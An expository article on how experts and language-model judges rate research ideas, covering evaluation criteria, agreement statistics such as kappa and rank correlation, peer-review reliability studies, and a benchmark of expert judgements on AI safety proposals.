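# Human and Automated Judging of Research Ideas

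## What research ideas are judged on, and how agreement is counted

A research idea is a question or hypothesis together with a plan for pursuing it. A proposal is a research idea written up at length. Someone has to judge ideas before the work starts because there isn't enough time or money to pursue them all. Supervisors judge their students' ideas, and panels judge applications for funding agencies. For most of the history of science, these judges were expert raters, people with research experience in the field. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do a good deal of this judging too, often on ideas that other language models wrote. An automated judge is a language model, or a system built on one, that scores or compares ideas.

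Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review them alongside ideas from a language model. One of the model's proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", will serve as the example. Chatbots give wrong answers in a confident tone, and users would like a number for how unsure the model is. The proposal is to have the model solve the same problem five times by different routes and compare every pair of solutions for consistency. The researcher then draws a graph in which the solutions are points, links join solutions that support each other, and tight linking is treated as a sign of low uncertainty.

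Three experts scored the proposal from 1 to 10 on several criteria. All three gave it a 6 for novelty, which on the review form means the differences from existing work are "probably enough to turn into a new paper". They gave it 8, 5 and 7 for feasibility.

### The criteria

Novelty is how far an idea differs in substance from existing knowledge and published work. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, also count a new combination of known elements, or a known method in a new setting, as novel. They note that researchers mostly use "originality" to mean the same thing.

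The resonance idea shows why the words "in substance" matter. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave machine-written proposals to experts and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The resonance proposal got the top similarity score, 5 out of 5, which means a one-to-one match with an existing method, in this case one from Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), *Generating with Confidence*. Their method samples several answers from a model, measures the similarity of each pair, uses those similarities as the weights of a graph, and computes uncertainty from the graph. The proposal's "resonance graph" is a weighted adjacency matrix in the earlier paper.

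Telling experts to presume plagiarism encourages them to find it, and in four cases researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the experts' score by two points or more. In this case, they confirmed the score. A generous rater could still call the remaining differences notable. The proposal has the language model compare the solutions, while Lin and colleagues use word overlap or a small separate classifier. But none of the three original reviewers named the earlier paper, so their 6s don't reflect a considered view that the differences were large enough.

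Value, which review forms also call significance or excitement, is separate from novelty. The prompt in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) has judges rate how important the contribution would be if the idea worked, ignoring novelty. A creative idea needs both novelty and value. The resonance idea does rather well on value, since Lin and colleagues found that a simple measure of how widely the answers scatter can reliably predict their quality, but it isn't creative because somebody else had already had it. A variant that links two solutions according to how many times both use the letter "e" would probably be new, but it wouldn't be creative either, because it would have no value.

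Soundness is whether the proposed method could support the conclusion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate criterion and tests models on 1,099 machine-learning proposals, using the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave the original submissions. Other studies count it as part of feasibility, or whether someone could carry out the plan. The lowest feasibility score on the form that Si and colleagues used covers both ideas that make no sense and experiments that nobody could implement. The rubric in *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) also puts "is the logic sound" under feasibility. Feasibility scores from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

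Feasibility also depends on who would do the work. Si and colleagues told reviewers to imagine a typical computer-science PhD student with one to two months, plenty of paid access to commercial models and few GPUs. The reviewer who gave the resonance idea an 8 thought ordinary calls to a commercial model would cover nearly all of the work. The reviewer who gave it a 5 complained that the proposal never explains how to measure "mutual support", the step that everything else depends on.

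Contextual fit is how well an idea suits its field, its timing, and the people and resources available to pursue it. Using an imaginary PhD student as the reference fixes some of these conditions in advance, but real groups differ. One reviewer pointed out that some of the rival methods in the experiment plan need graphics processors. A group without them could build the resonance method but could not show that it beats the alternatives. Timing also matters, since the idea might well have been new at the start of 2023, but by mid-2024 the matching paper had been out for a year.

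A single overall score hides most of the differences between criteria. In the reviews that Si and colleagues collected, the overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility (1 means that two scores rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated). The reviewers were in effect scoring how interesting an idea was. Novelty and feasibility scores also differ for machine-written ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many models score above 0.6 for novelty and below 0.5 for feasibility.

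### Why an idea is harder to judge than a result

Judges see research ideas before the experiments "have produced results" (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*). They therefore can't evaluate an idea as they would a proof, by looking for gaps, or a program, by running tests, or a finished paper, by examining its results. Expected effectiveness, another criterion on many forms, is explicitly a forecast.

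Judges use stand-ins for an idea's eventual worth, such as a rubric score or a prediction of whether a conference would accept the paper, and *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that different stand-ins measure different things. Carrying out the idea would be a more direct test, but it is expensive, and a bad result may be due to poor execution. For some research, even finished work is weak evidence of the idea's worth. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) give the example of forecasting the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet. Their *TASTE* benchmark, which tests how well models judge AI safety proposals, uses experienced researchers' preferences as gold labels, the verdicts counted as correct when scoring a judge.

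A full research idea makes the judge weigh method, feasibility and promise all at once. For this reason, *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) studied research questions alone instead of whole ideas.

Judges agree more when they have a known answer to compare ideas with. In *Re-Search* (2026), annotators looked at 498 pairs of short idea descriptions and chose the one in each pair that was closer to a hidden, known solution. Their agreement was 0.83 on kappa, a scale (computed below) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had no such solution, and they agreed with each other less than conference reviewers do about finished papers.

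### One idea at a time, or two

The 1-to-10 form uses pointwise judging, in which the rater scores one idea at a time. In pairwise judging, the rater sees two ideas and picks the better one.

Pairwise judging avoids the problem that one person's 6 is another person's 8, but it cannot reveal that both ideas are bad. It can also require many more judgements. Scoring 200 ideas takes 200 judgements, whereas comparing every pair takes 19,900. Ordinary sorting would need far fewer comparisons, but it relies on consistent preferences, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that pairwise preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). Si and colleagues used a Swiss tournament, as in chess. In each of five rounds, proposals are paired with opponents that have similar scores, and the winner earns a point, so 200 ideas need about 500 comparisons.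 They had found that language models were poor at predicting a paper's review scores directly, but that the best model, given one accepted and one rejected paper, could pick the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

It is less clear whether pairwise verdicts are more trustworthy in general. Automated judges tend to agree better with people when they compare texts, but comparison also makes them more sensitive to irrelevant features. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added irrelevant but appealing features to texts, which flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of absolute scores. They used model outputs in general, so the figures may not apply to research proposals. The format made little difference on the safety proposals in *TASTE*, where Baig and colleagues report that the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the gold labels 60% of the time when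 it compared pairs and 58% when it scored proposals singly.

The order in which two ideas appear can also sway a pairwise judge. Studies usually guard against this by showing each pair in both orders, as Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did for each of five criteria in *Distill, Debate, Discover*. Some studies use both formats. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), automated judges first scored 70 proposals individually on six dimensions and then ranked those that addressed the same research question.

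### Counting agreement

The scores in this table are invented. Two raters score six ideas from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counts as a vote to pursue the idea.

| Idea | Rater A | Rater B | A would pursue | B would pursue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | yes | no |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | no | yes |

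The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It depends on what counts as a verdict. The raters never give an idea the same exact score, so their agreement on scores is 0%. They agree on whether to pursue four of the six ideas, or 67%, and on which idea is better in 14 of the 15 possible pairs, or 93%.

Each of these measures should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. For a choice between two ideas, that is 50%. For yes-or-no votes, it depends on how often each rater says yes. Both raters here say yes to five ideas out of six. If they did so at random, they would both say yes 5/6 × 5/6 of the time and both say no 1/6 × 1/6 of the time, so they would agree on 26/36 of the ideas, or 72%. They actually agreed on 67%, which is below chance.

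Kappa builds this correction in:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the table, kappa is (0.667 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722), or −0.2, which is slightly worse than chance. This is Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters. *Re-Search* uses Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two.

Rank correlation compares the two raters' orderings without using the cut-off. The common version is Spearman's, which converts each rater's scores into ranks. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of ideas and d is the difference between an idea's two ranks. The raters rank the first four ideas identically and swap the last two, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

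So the same twelve scores give near-perfect agreement by rank correlation and none by kappa, and both results are correct. A funder with money for four projects would pick the same four using either rater's scores, but a funder screening out bad ideas would find none that both raters call bad. Six ideas is also far too few for a stable kappa. Swapping Rater B's last two scores would raise kappa from −0.2 to 1, but the rank correlation only from 0.94 to 1.

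F1 applies when one side's verdicts serve as gold labels. Suppose Rater A's votes are the gold labels and Rater B is the judge under test. Precision is the share of B's yeses that are right (4 of 5), recall is the share of A's yeses that B found (4 of 5), and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.8. For the noes, precision, recall and F1 are all zero. Macro F1 averages the categories with equal weight and comes to 0.4, well below the 67% agreement. Schopf and Färber use macro F1 for their five grades of novelty, since only 75 of their 1,381 ideas have the lowest grade and 436 have the middle one. They add the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's grade and the gold one, because an error of one grade is less serious than an error of four.

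Published agreement figures also need to be compared with chance. Zhang and colleagues describe a novelty judge that matched expert labels on 81% of 32 ideas, with a kappa of 0.59. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have given about 54% agreement, so the judge did better than chance, though on a small sample. *IdeaTaste* (2026) is an extreme case. It uses an automated judge to decide whether two proposals contain the same idea, and the judge finds a full match in fewer than one pair in a thousand. On a random sample of pairs, a rater who answered "different" every time without reading would agree with that judge more than 99.9% of the time.

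Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In Ma and colleagues' study, the two human raters gave the same verdict on only 44% of comparisons, but they preferred opposite proposals on just 10%. In the other 46%, one rater declared a tie and the other had a preference. The raters therefore had 44% "exact agreement" but 90% "non-contradiction". The 90% figure overstates their agreement, since raters who picked at random among win, lose and tie would avoid contradiction 78% of the time, and a rater who always declared a tie would never contradict anyone.

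Rank correlations for ideas tend to be modest. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a panel of automated judges reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.39 with experts' novelty ratings on 98 proposals. At that level of agreement, the idea the panel ranks highest could still be one the experts considered unoriginal.

### Why automated judges came into use

Researchers use automated judges mainly because there are too many ideas for experts to review. Si and colleagues had their system write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, of which about 200 per topic remained after near-duplicates were removed. Their experts spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, so reviewing every remaining idea three times would have required 4,200 reviews and about 2,240 hours, whereas the whole study collected 298 reviews. The team therefore had a language model rank the proposals first and sent only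 a small selection to people, even though the experts disagreed with each other, which limits how much an automated judge's agreement with them can prove.

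## Collecting expert ratings and finding out how far experts agree

Expert scores are useful only if they reflect the ideas themselves, but reviewers may also respond to the topic, the polish of the writing or a guess about the author. Si and colleagues designed their study to remove those influences when comparing how experts rated ideas from a language model and ideas from other experts.

### Running the comparison

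The team advertised for participants on messaging channels for language researchers, on Twitter and at a conference, and required each participant to have at least one paper at a major AI venue. Forty-nine people wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them. Twenty-four did both, though nobody reviewed their own idea. Writers received $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five ideas that reviewers scored highest, and reviewers received $25 per review.

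The writers had ten days and spent an average of five and a half hours. Thirty-seven of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compared the model's ideas with these researchers' ordinary ideas, not their best.

Every idea was about prompting, or how to instruct a language model, and fell under one of seven topics such as factuality, coding or mathematics. Each writer picked a topic and the model then produced an idea on the same one, so eleven human ideas about factuality were compared with eleven from the model. Without this matching, reviewers who found factuality more exciting than coding could have biased the comparison.

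All proposals followed the same template, from problem statement to fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them in a uniform style, and the first author checked that the human ideas had lost no content. In a small trial, experts trying to distinguish human from machine-written proposals were right half the time, no better than guessing. The model's proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones, and some reviewers may have mistaken the extra detail for substance.

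Each reviewer chose two topics and received between two and seven anonymous proposals, with at least one from a person, at least one from the model, and none from the reviewer's own institution. Each proposal went to two to four reviewers, who scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10. The form defined the points on each scale, and reviewers were asked to explain their scores in writing. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to an existing paper to show why an idea wasn't new, which suggests that reviewers took the job seriously.

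There were three groups of 49 ideas: ideas written by people, the model's ideas that an automated ranker placed highest, and the model's ideas that the first author picked by hand. The two groups of model ideas had 17 ideas in common.

| Ideas | Novelty | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 4.84 | 6.61 | 4.68 |
| Written by the model, ranked automatically | 5.64 | 6.34 | 4.85 |
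| Written by the model, picked by a researcher | 5.81 | 6.44 | 5.34 |

Researchers usually check such differences with a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the gap that chance would tend to produce. The test assumes that observations are independent, but reviews of the same idea all depend on that idea, and reviews by the same person all depend on how generously that person scores. Si and colleagues therefore ran the test in three ways: on individual reviews, on the average score for each idea, and on each reviewer's average score for machine-written ideas minus their average for human ones.

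The automatically ranked ideas scored higher on novelty by 0.80, 0.76 and 0.94 points respectively, and all three gaps were statistically significant. Their lead on excitement was significant when tested by review and by reviewer but not by idea, so the choice of test can matter. They scored slightly lower on feasibility in all three tests, but never significantly. The study therefore gives good evidence that experts saw more novelty in the model's ideas, but it doesn't settle whether those ideas are less feasible. A follow-up study examined whether the advantage lasts once somebody does the research.

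### How often the reviewers agreed

An average over 49 ideas can be dependable even when the score for any single idea isn't, because individual errors partly cancel out. To see how dependable the single scores were, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. They averaged the results over 20 random splits.

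The reviewers agreed 56.1% of the time. The table compares this with figures for finished papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and for the best automated judge the team tried.

| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers at ICLR 2024 | Finished papers | 71.9% |
| Committees at NeurIPS 2021 | Finished papers | 66.0% |
| Expert reviewers in the study | Ideas | 56.1% |
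| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs | Ideas | 53.3% |
| Chance | | 50.0% |

The ICLR figure is the fairest comparison because the team calculated it by the same method. The most likely reason for the gap of nearly 16 points is that reviewers of ideas have no experimental results to consider.

The figure for automated judges is dated, since it describes models from 2024. The other judges tried, including GPT-4o, scored between 43.3% and 51.7%. These percentages are all consistent with a test set of 60 ideas (53.3% is 32 out of 60). With so few ideas, luck alone would typically move a score by six or seven points, so the test can't establish that the best judge was worse than the experts or better than random guessing. The judges also had a somewhat easier target than the experts, because the team compared them with the average of all of an idea's reviewers instead of half of them.

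The lowest score, 43.3%, went to the reviewing component of the AI Scientist, an automated research system. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the same component scored 65% on a balanced set of finished conference papers, against 66% for people. Its skill at reviewing papers evidently didn't carry over to ideas. Automated reviewing of papers has since stayed level or improved slightly. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports 69% for its reviewer and 66% for people on papers from before the model's training data ended. On later papers, both scored 66%.

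### Conference committees

The NeurIPS figure of 66% comes from a 2021 experiment in which the organisers picked a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two committees that did not know about each other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees made different decisions on 23% of 882 papers. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have differed on 35%.

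The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and where they agreed, it was mostly on rejections. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Leaving out withdrawn papers, the second committee accepted 48% of the papers that the first accepted and rejected 83% of those it rejected. *The AI Scientist* reports the average of these two rates, 66%, as the accuracy instead of the 77% overall agreement, so that the many easy rejections don't inflate the figure.

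The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks and other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is discouraging if the goal is to have experts pick the best few from hundreds of ideas.

NeurIPS had run a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, in which the committees disagreed with each other on 43 of 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analyzed that year's scores to find out why. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after adjusting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

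The scores also poorly predicted the impact of accepted papers. Seven years later, the correlation between scores and citations for these papers was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The scores did correlate with citations for rejected papers, and Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

Lack of time or expertise can't fully explain why experts disagree. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about the papers' relative merits roughly a third of the time.

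### Grant panels

Grant applications are closer to research ideas than conference papers are, because the work hasn't happened yet. The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review. An earlier Austrian study of 23,414 ratings, *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012), found a value of 0.26.

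These numbers can be converted into a measure closer to the agreement rates above. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers whose scores correlate at r will put a random pair of applications in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For the Norwegian funders, this probability is 56% to 59%, close to what Si and colleagues found for ideas, although the tests differ.

Averaging reviews raises reliability, but slowly. The funders used three to five reviews per application on average, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take at least 8 reviewers per application at the most consistent funder and about 14 at the least consistent.

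Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that correcting for each reviewer's habitual strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more points on which informed people differ, or because funders sent them the most complicated applications.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* did find high agreement among the reviewers of a large European programme, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal is good, reviewers will give similar scores even if they cannot tell which is better. This effect appears at one of the Norwegian funders, whose reviewers' scores were the closest together of the four but whose intraclass correlation was the lowest.

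Reliability rises when the applications differ more in quality. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites seven earlier studies with reliabilities between 0.00 and 0.50. Several of them looked only at a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%, and reliability was higher over the full range. An agreement figure therefore depends on the ideas as well as the experts, and it may not hold for a stronger or more varied batch.

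### Errors that experts share

Adding reviewers can average out random errors, but not errors most reviewers make in the same direction. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for such errors in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The 150 short proposals set out hypotheses for research on endocrine-related disease. The team randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored each one's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

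To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in published research. After adjusting for topic, the author's record and the presentation, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel one. The penalty applied mainly to the most novel fifth of proposals, while among the more conventional ones, slightly more novelty raised the score.

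This result is less secure than its size suggests, because without the adjustments the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points and is no longer statistically significant. Nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random, and Boudreau and colleagues also say they can't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

A second finding is firmer because it relies on the random assignment. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research, with a difference of about one point between the nearest and the furthest. Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that specialists see more of a proposal's faults. A panel of specialists and a panel of generalists could therefore each be consistent and still reach different verdicts.

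Boudreau and colleagues found a novelty penalty, whereas in the study by Si and colleagues, ideas that reviewers thought novel also got higher overall scores. The results may differ because the studies measured novelty differently. Si and colleagues used reviewers' own impressions, while Boudreau and colleagues counted unfamiliar combinations of keywords. A reviewer could like an idea that feels fresh and still distrust one that joins two subjects nobody has joined before.

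### Agreement as the definition of creativity

Psychologists who study creativity also lacked an outside standard, so one of them, Teresa Amabile, made expert agreement the standard. Her Consensual Assessment Technique, published in 1982, rests on the definition that a product is creative to the extent that judges who know the field, working separately, agree that it is.

*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes a procedure in which judges work alone, without training or a definition of creativity from the researcher. They rate the products against each other instead of against the best work in the field, and each judge sees them in a different random order. For a new kind of task, the judges also rate qualities such as technical skill, so that researchers can check that they aren't simply rating well-made products as creative.

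The researchers then calculate the reliability of the judges' combined rating from the number of judges, n, and the average correlation between two judges, r:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Researchers usually accept a result of 0.70 or more, and can then average the ratings. Hennessey and colleagues hold that no further proof of validity is then needed, because the technique defines creativity by expert agreement.

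The formula gives larger panels higher reliability even when their judges agree no more closely. Ten judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.2 reach a reliability of 0.71 and pass. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) describes a comparison by Kaufman, Baer and colleagues in which 106 college students rated poems with a reliability of 0.94, against 0.83 for ten expert poets. Adjusted to a panel of ten, the students' reliability dropped to 0.53. High reliability in a large panel shows that its average rating is stable, but individual judges may still disagree a good deal.

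When agreement is low, the definition gives no creativity score. The judges may have been the wrong people, the products may have been too similar, or the field may have no shared standard, and the ratings alone can't show which. Adding judges would raise the reliability without making any two of them agree more. Training them would bring their ratings closer together, but the agreement would then partly reflect the training. Cseh and Jeffries list low agreement as one of the problems that the technique still has no settled procedure for handling.

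Even if reviewers agreed closely about a research idea, they could all be wrong about its novelty, which is partly a matter of fact. The resonance proposal's three reviewers gave it identical novelty scores, and none of them mentioned the earlier paper. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate the general point with two hypothetical committees that accept papers according to the number of references, whose decisions would be perfectly consistent and wrong.

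The same caution applies to panels of language models. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of models disagreed with each other less than the NeurIPS committees did, especially when the models came from the same family. Models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

### The limit on a judge's score

Researchers usually score an automated judge by how often it matches expert verdicts, as the TASTE benchmark does. If the experts are sometimes wrong, even a judge that is always right will lose marks. Researchers can work out the size of that loss from how often two experts agree.

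Suppose that one idea in each pair really is better, and that each of two raters picks it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Their agreement rate is therefore

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Multiplying this out gives a = 2p² − 2p + 1, and so 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)². If the raters do better than chance, 2p − 1 is positive, and taking the square root gives

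p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If the raters agree on 68% of pairs, 2a − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and p is 0.80. A judge that was always right would therefore match one of these raters on only 80% of pairs, and a third rater of the same ability would match on 68%. A judge that matched on 74% would be better than the experts, because it would be right on 90% of pairs (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74), while each expert is right on 80%.

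In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), independent reviewers of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences agreed 61% of the time on which of two finished papers was better, which puts the limit at 73%. The real limit is probably somewhat higher, because different people had scored the two papers in each pair, so some of the disagreement was only a difference in leniency.

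The 56.1% agreement that Si and colleagues found among their reviewers implies that a judge could score at most about 67%. This limit is a rough estimate because their test used top and bottom quarters instead of pairs. Still, their best automated judge scored 53.3%, well below that limit, so disagreement among the experts is unlikely to be the only reason for its poor result.

The formula assumes, among other things, that the two raters are equally good. Raters who are right on 90% and 72.5% of pairs also agree on 68% of them, but a perfect judge would score 90% against the first rater and 72.5% against the second.

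The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 36% of pairs are so easy that every rater gets them right, and that raters can only guess at the rest. They would again agree 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but a faultless judge would also score 68%. If the raters are equally good and never do worse than chance on any pair, the true limit lies between their agreement rate and the formula's answer, here between 68% and 80%. Difficulty does vary in practice. Hesselberg and colleagues traced about a quarter of the variation in reviewers' disagreement to the applications themselves.

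The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent, which a shared bias like the one Boudreau and colleagues describe would violate. Suppose all raters judge the same 80% of pairs correctly and make the same biased error on the other 20%. They always agree, so the formula gives a limit of 100%. A judge that made no errors would match them on only 80% of pairs, while one with the same bias would match them on every pair.

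The hardest assumption to defend is that each pair has a single right answer. If half of the variation in reviewers' scores is personal opinion, as Cortes and Lawrence estimate, two experts can disagree without either being mistaken. The arithmetic still works if p stands for the share of experts who prefer the more popular idea and the two raters are drawn at random. But the result is then a limit on how well a judge can predict the choices of an expert whose tastes are unknown, and a judge reaches that limit by always choosing the idea most experts prefer. A judge that had learned one expert's tastes could exceed the limit when predicting that expert's choices.

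## Getting more reliable verdicts from experts

Adding reviewers raises reliability slowly and at some expense. Organisers can instead improve each reviewer's verdict and drop the verdicts that reviewers themselves doubt. The best-known method for improving verdicts is Delphi, in which experts answer a question separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, usually over several rounds. A later method, IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), also lets experts talk to each other. They answer alone, discuss their differences, and answer again privately, and the organisers combine the second answers.

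Baig and colleagues built TASTE using a procedure much like IDEA, except that they kept each researcher's revised scores separate. They also measured agreement at each step, so readers can see which steps helped.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote the proposals. The team gave it 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship in AI safety. The model inferred questions that could have prompted these proposals, then wrote 80 new ones for each question. After several rounds of mostly automated filtering, three proposals remained for each of 45 questions, or 135 in all, each under 300 words.

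Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each researcher first worked alone and had 90 minutes for five questions. They scored the overall quality of each proposal from 1 to 5, where 1 means a typical language-model idea, 3 means something a research fellow might suggest, and 5 means an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher. They also rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong.

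The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair spent an hour discussing their disagreements on the same five questions, and each researcher then revised their own scores. Two people who have just talked tend to agree whether or not they are right, so the team compared each researcher's verdicts with those of the two people in the other pair.

The table shows how often they agreed. A comparison sets one researcher's preference against an outsider's, and ties don't count.

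| Verdicts included | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, before discussion | 328 | 53% |
| Same question, before discussion, strong confidence | 70 | 59% |
| Same question, after discussion | 285 | 49% |
| Same question, after discussion, strong confidence | 58 | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 18 | 83% |
| Different questions, after discussion, strong confidence | 830 | 64% |
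| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 135 | 79% |
| Final benchmark | 85 | 77% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 53% before and 49% after. Selecting only confident verdicts raised agreement to 59% before discussion and 68% after. Agreement on medium-confidence verdicts fell from 49% to 42%. Talking to a colleague may have taught researchers which of their verdicts other people would share, without making their verdicts better on average.

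These samples are small, though. With 58 comparisons, the typical chance error (one standard deviation) is about six points, so the rise from 59% to 68% could be luck. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that person's agreement with outsiders was 62%, compared with 59% for all of their solo verdicts.

The benefit of discussion might also come only from combining two people's opinions. To test this, Baig and colleagues took the strong-confidence verdicts from before the discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement was 57%, no better than without averaging. Discussion therefore seems to add something that averaging doesn't, but this test had only 44 comparisons.

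After discussion, researchers' agreement with outsiders rose from 68% to 83% when counting only pairs of proposals they had scored at least two points apart, though this left only 18 comparisons. The two-point gap did not help before discussion, when confident researchers agreed with outsiders on just 46% of such pairs.

To get more cases, the team also paired proposals written for different questions, which was possible because all proposals were scored on the same 1-to-5 scale. Often no single outsider had scored both proposals in such a pair, so the team drew one outsider's score for each proposal at random and checked which was higher. Outsiders differ in strictness, so this method probably understates agreement a little.

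The filters left 166 pairs. Four proposals each appeared in 21 to 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten pairs, which reduced the benchmark to 92. Outsiders agreed with the gold labels on 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. Removing pairs at random to meet the cap would have given agreement between 70% and 82%. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where an outsider had scored both proposals.

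The filters left little data. Four researchers comparing three proposals on each of 45 questions can produce 540 verdicts on same-question pairs, but only 19 passed. Of the 135 proposals, 85 don't appear in the benchmark. Six of the ten researchers supplied the 92 gold labels, and three of those six supplied 79. The benchmark therefore mostly reflects the tastes of three people, although the outsiders' agreement suggests that others share them to some extent.

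The 77% agreement figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team justified its filters by showing that they raised agreement, and then estimated final agreement from the same data. A fresh set of proposals would be a better test. The team collected verdicts on 24 more questions, using a slightly different way of generating proposals and only four of the researchers. Agreement was much lower, and the team excluded those verdicts as lower-quality data. They may be lower quality, but the procedure may also work less well than the main dataset suggests.

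### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 summarise 129 disagreements, draw up a list of causes and assign each disagreement a main cause.

| Main cause | Share | Can discussion settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Yes |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Sometimes, but clearer writing would be better |
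| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% | Yes, or clearer instructions could |
| They had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Rarely |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Rarely |
| Other | 19% | Varies |

Errors and unclear text or instructions account for 37% of the disagreements, and real differences of opinion account for 44%. In one recorded discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) because it was a simple first step that other work could build on, while the researcher's partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's points, but their rankings hardly changed.

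Agreement with outsiders didn't rise after discussion over the full set of verdicts. It could have risen from 53% to about 70% if discussion had resolved every disagreement in the first four rows. Perhaps many of the errors were too small to change which proposal a researcher preferred, or researchers who corrected one mistake still disagreed for another reason.

The two largest causes of disagreement need different remedies. Experiments can, at least in principle, show whether a technique generalises, but not how much weight novelty should get relative to tractability. A funder can set those weights in advance, which would raise agreement among experts without improving their judgement.

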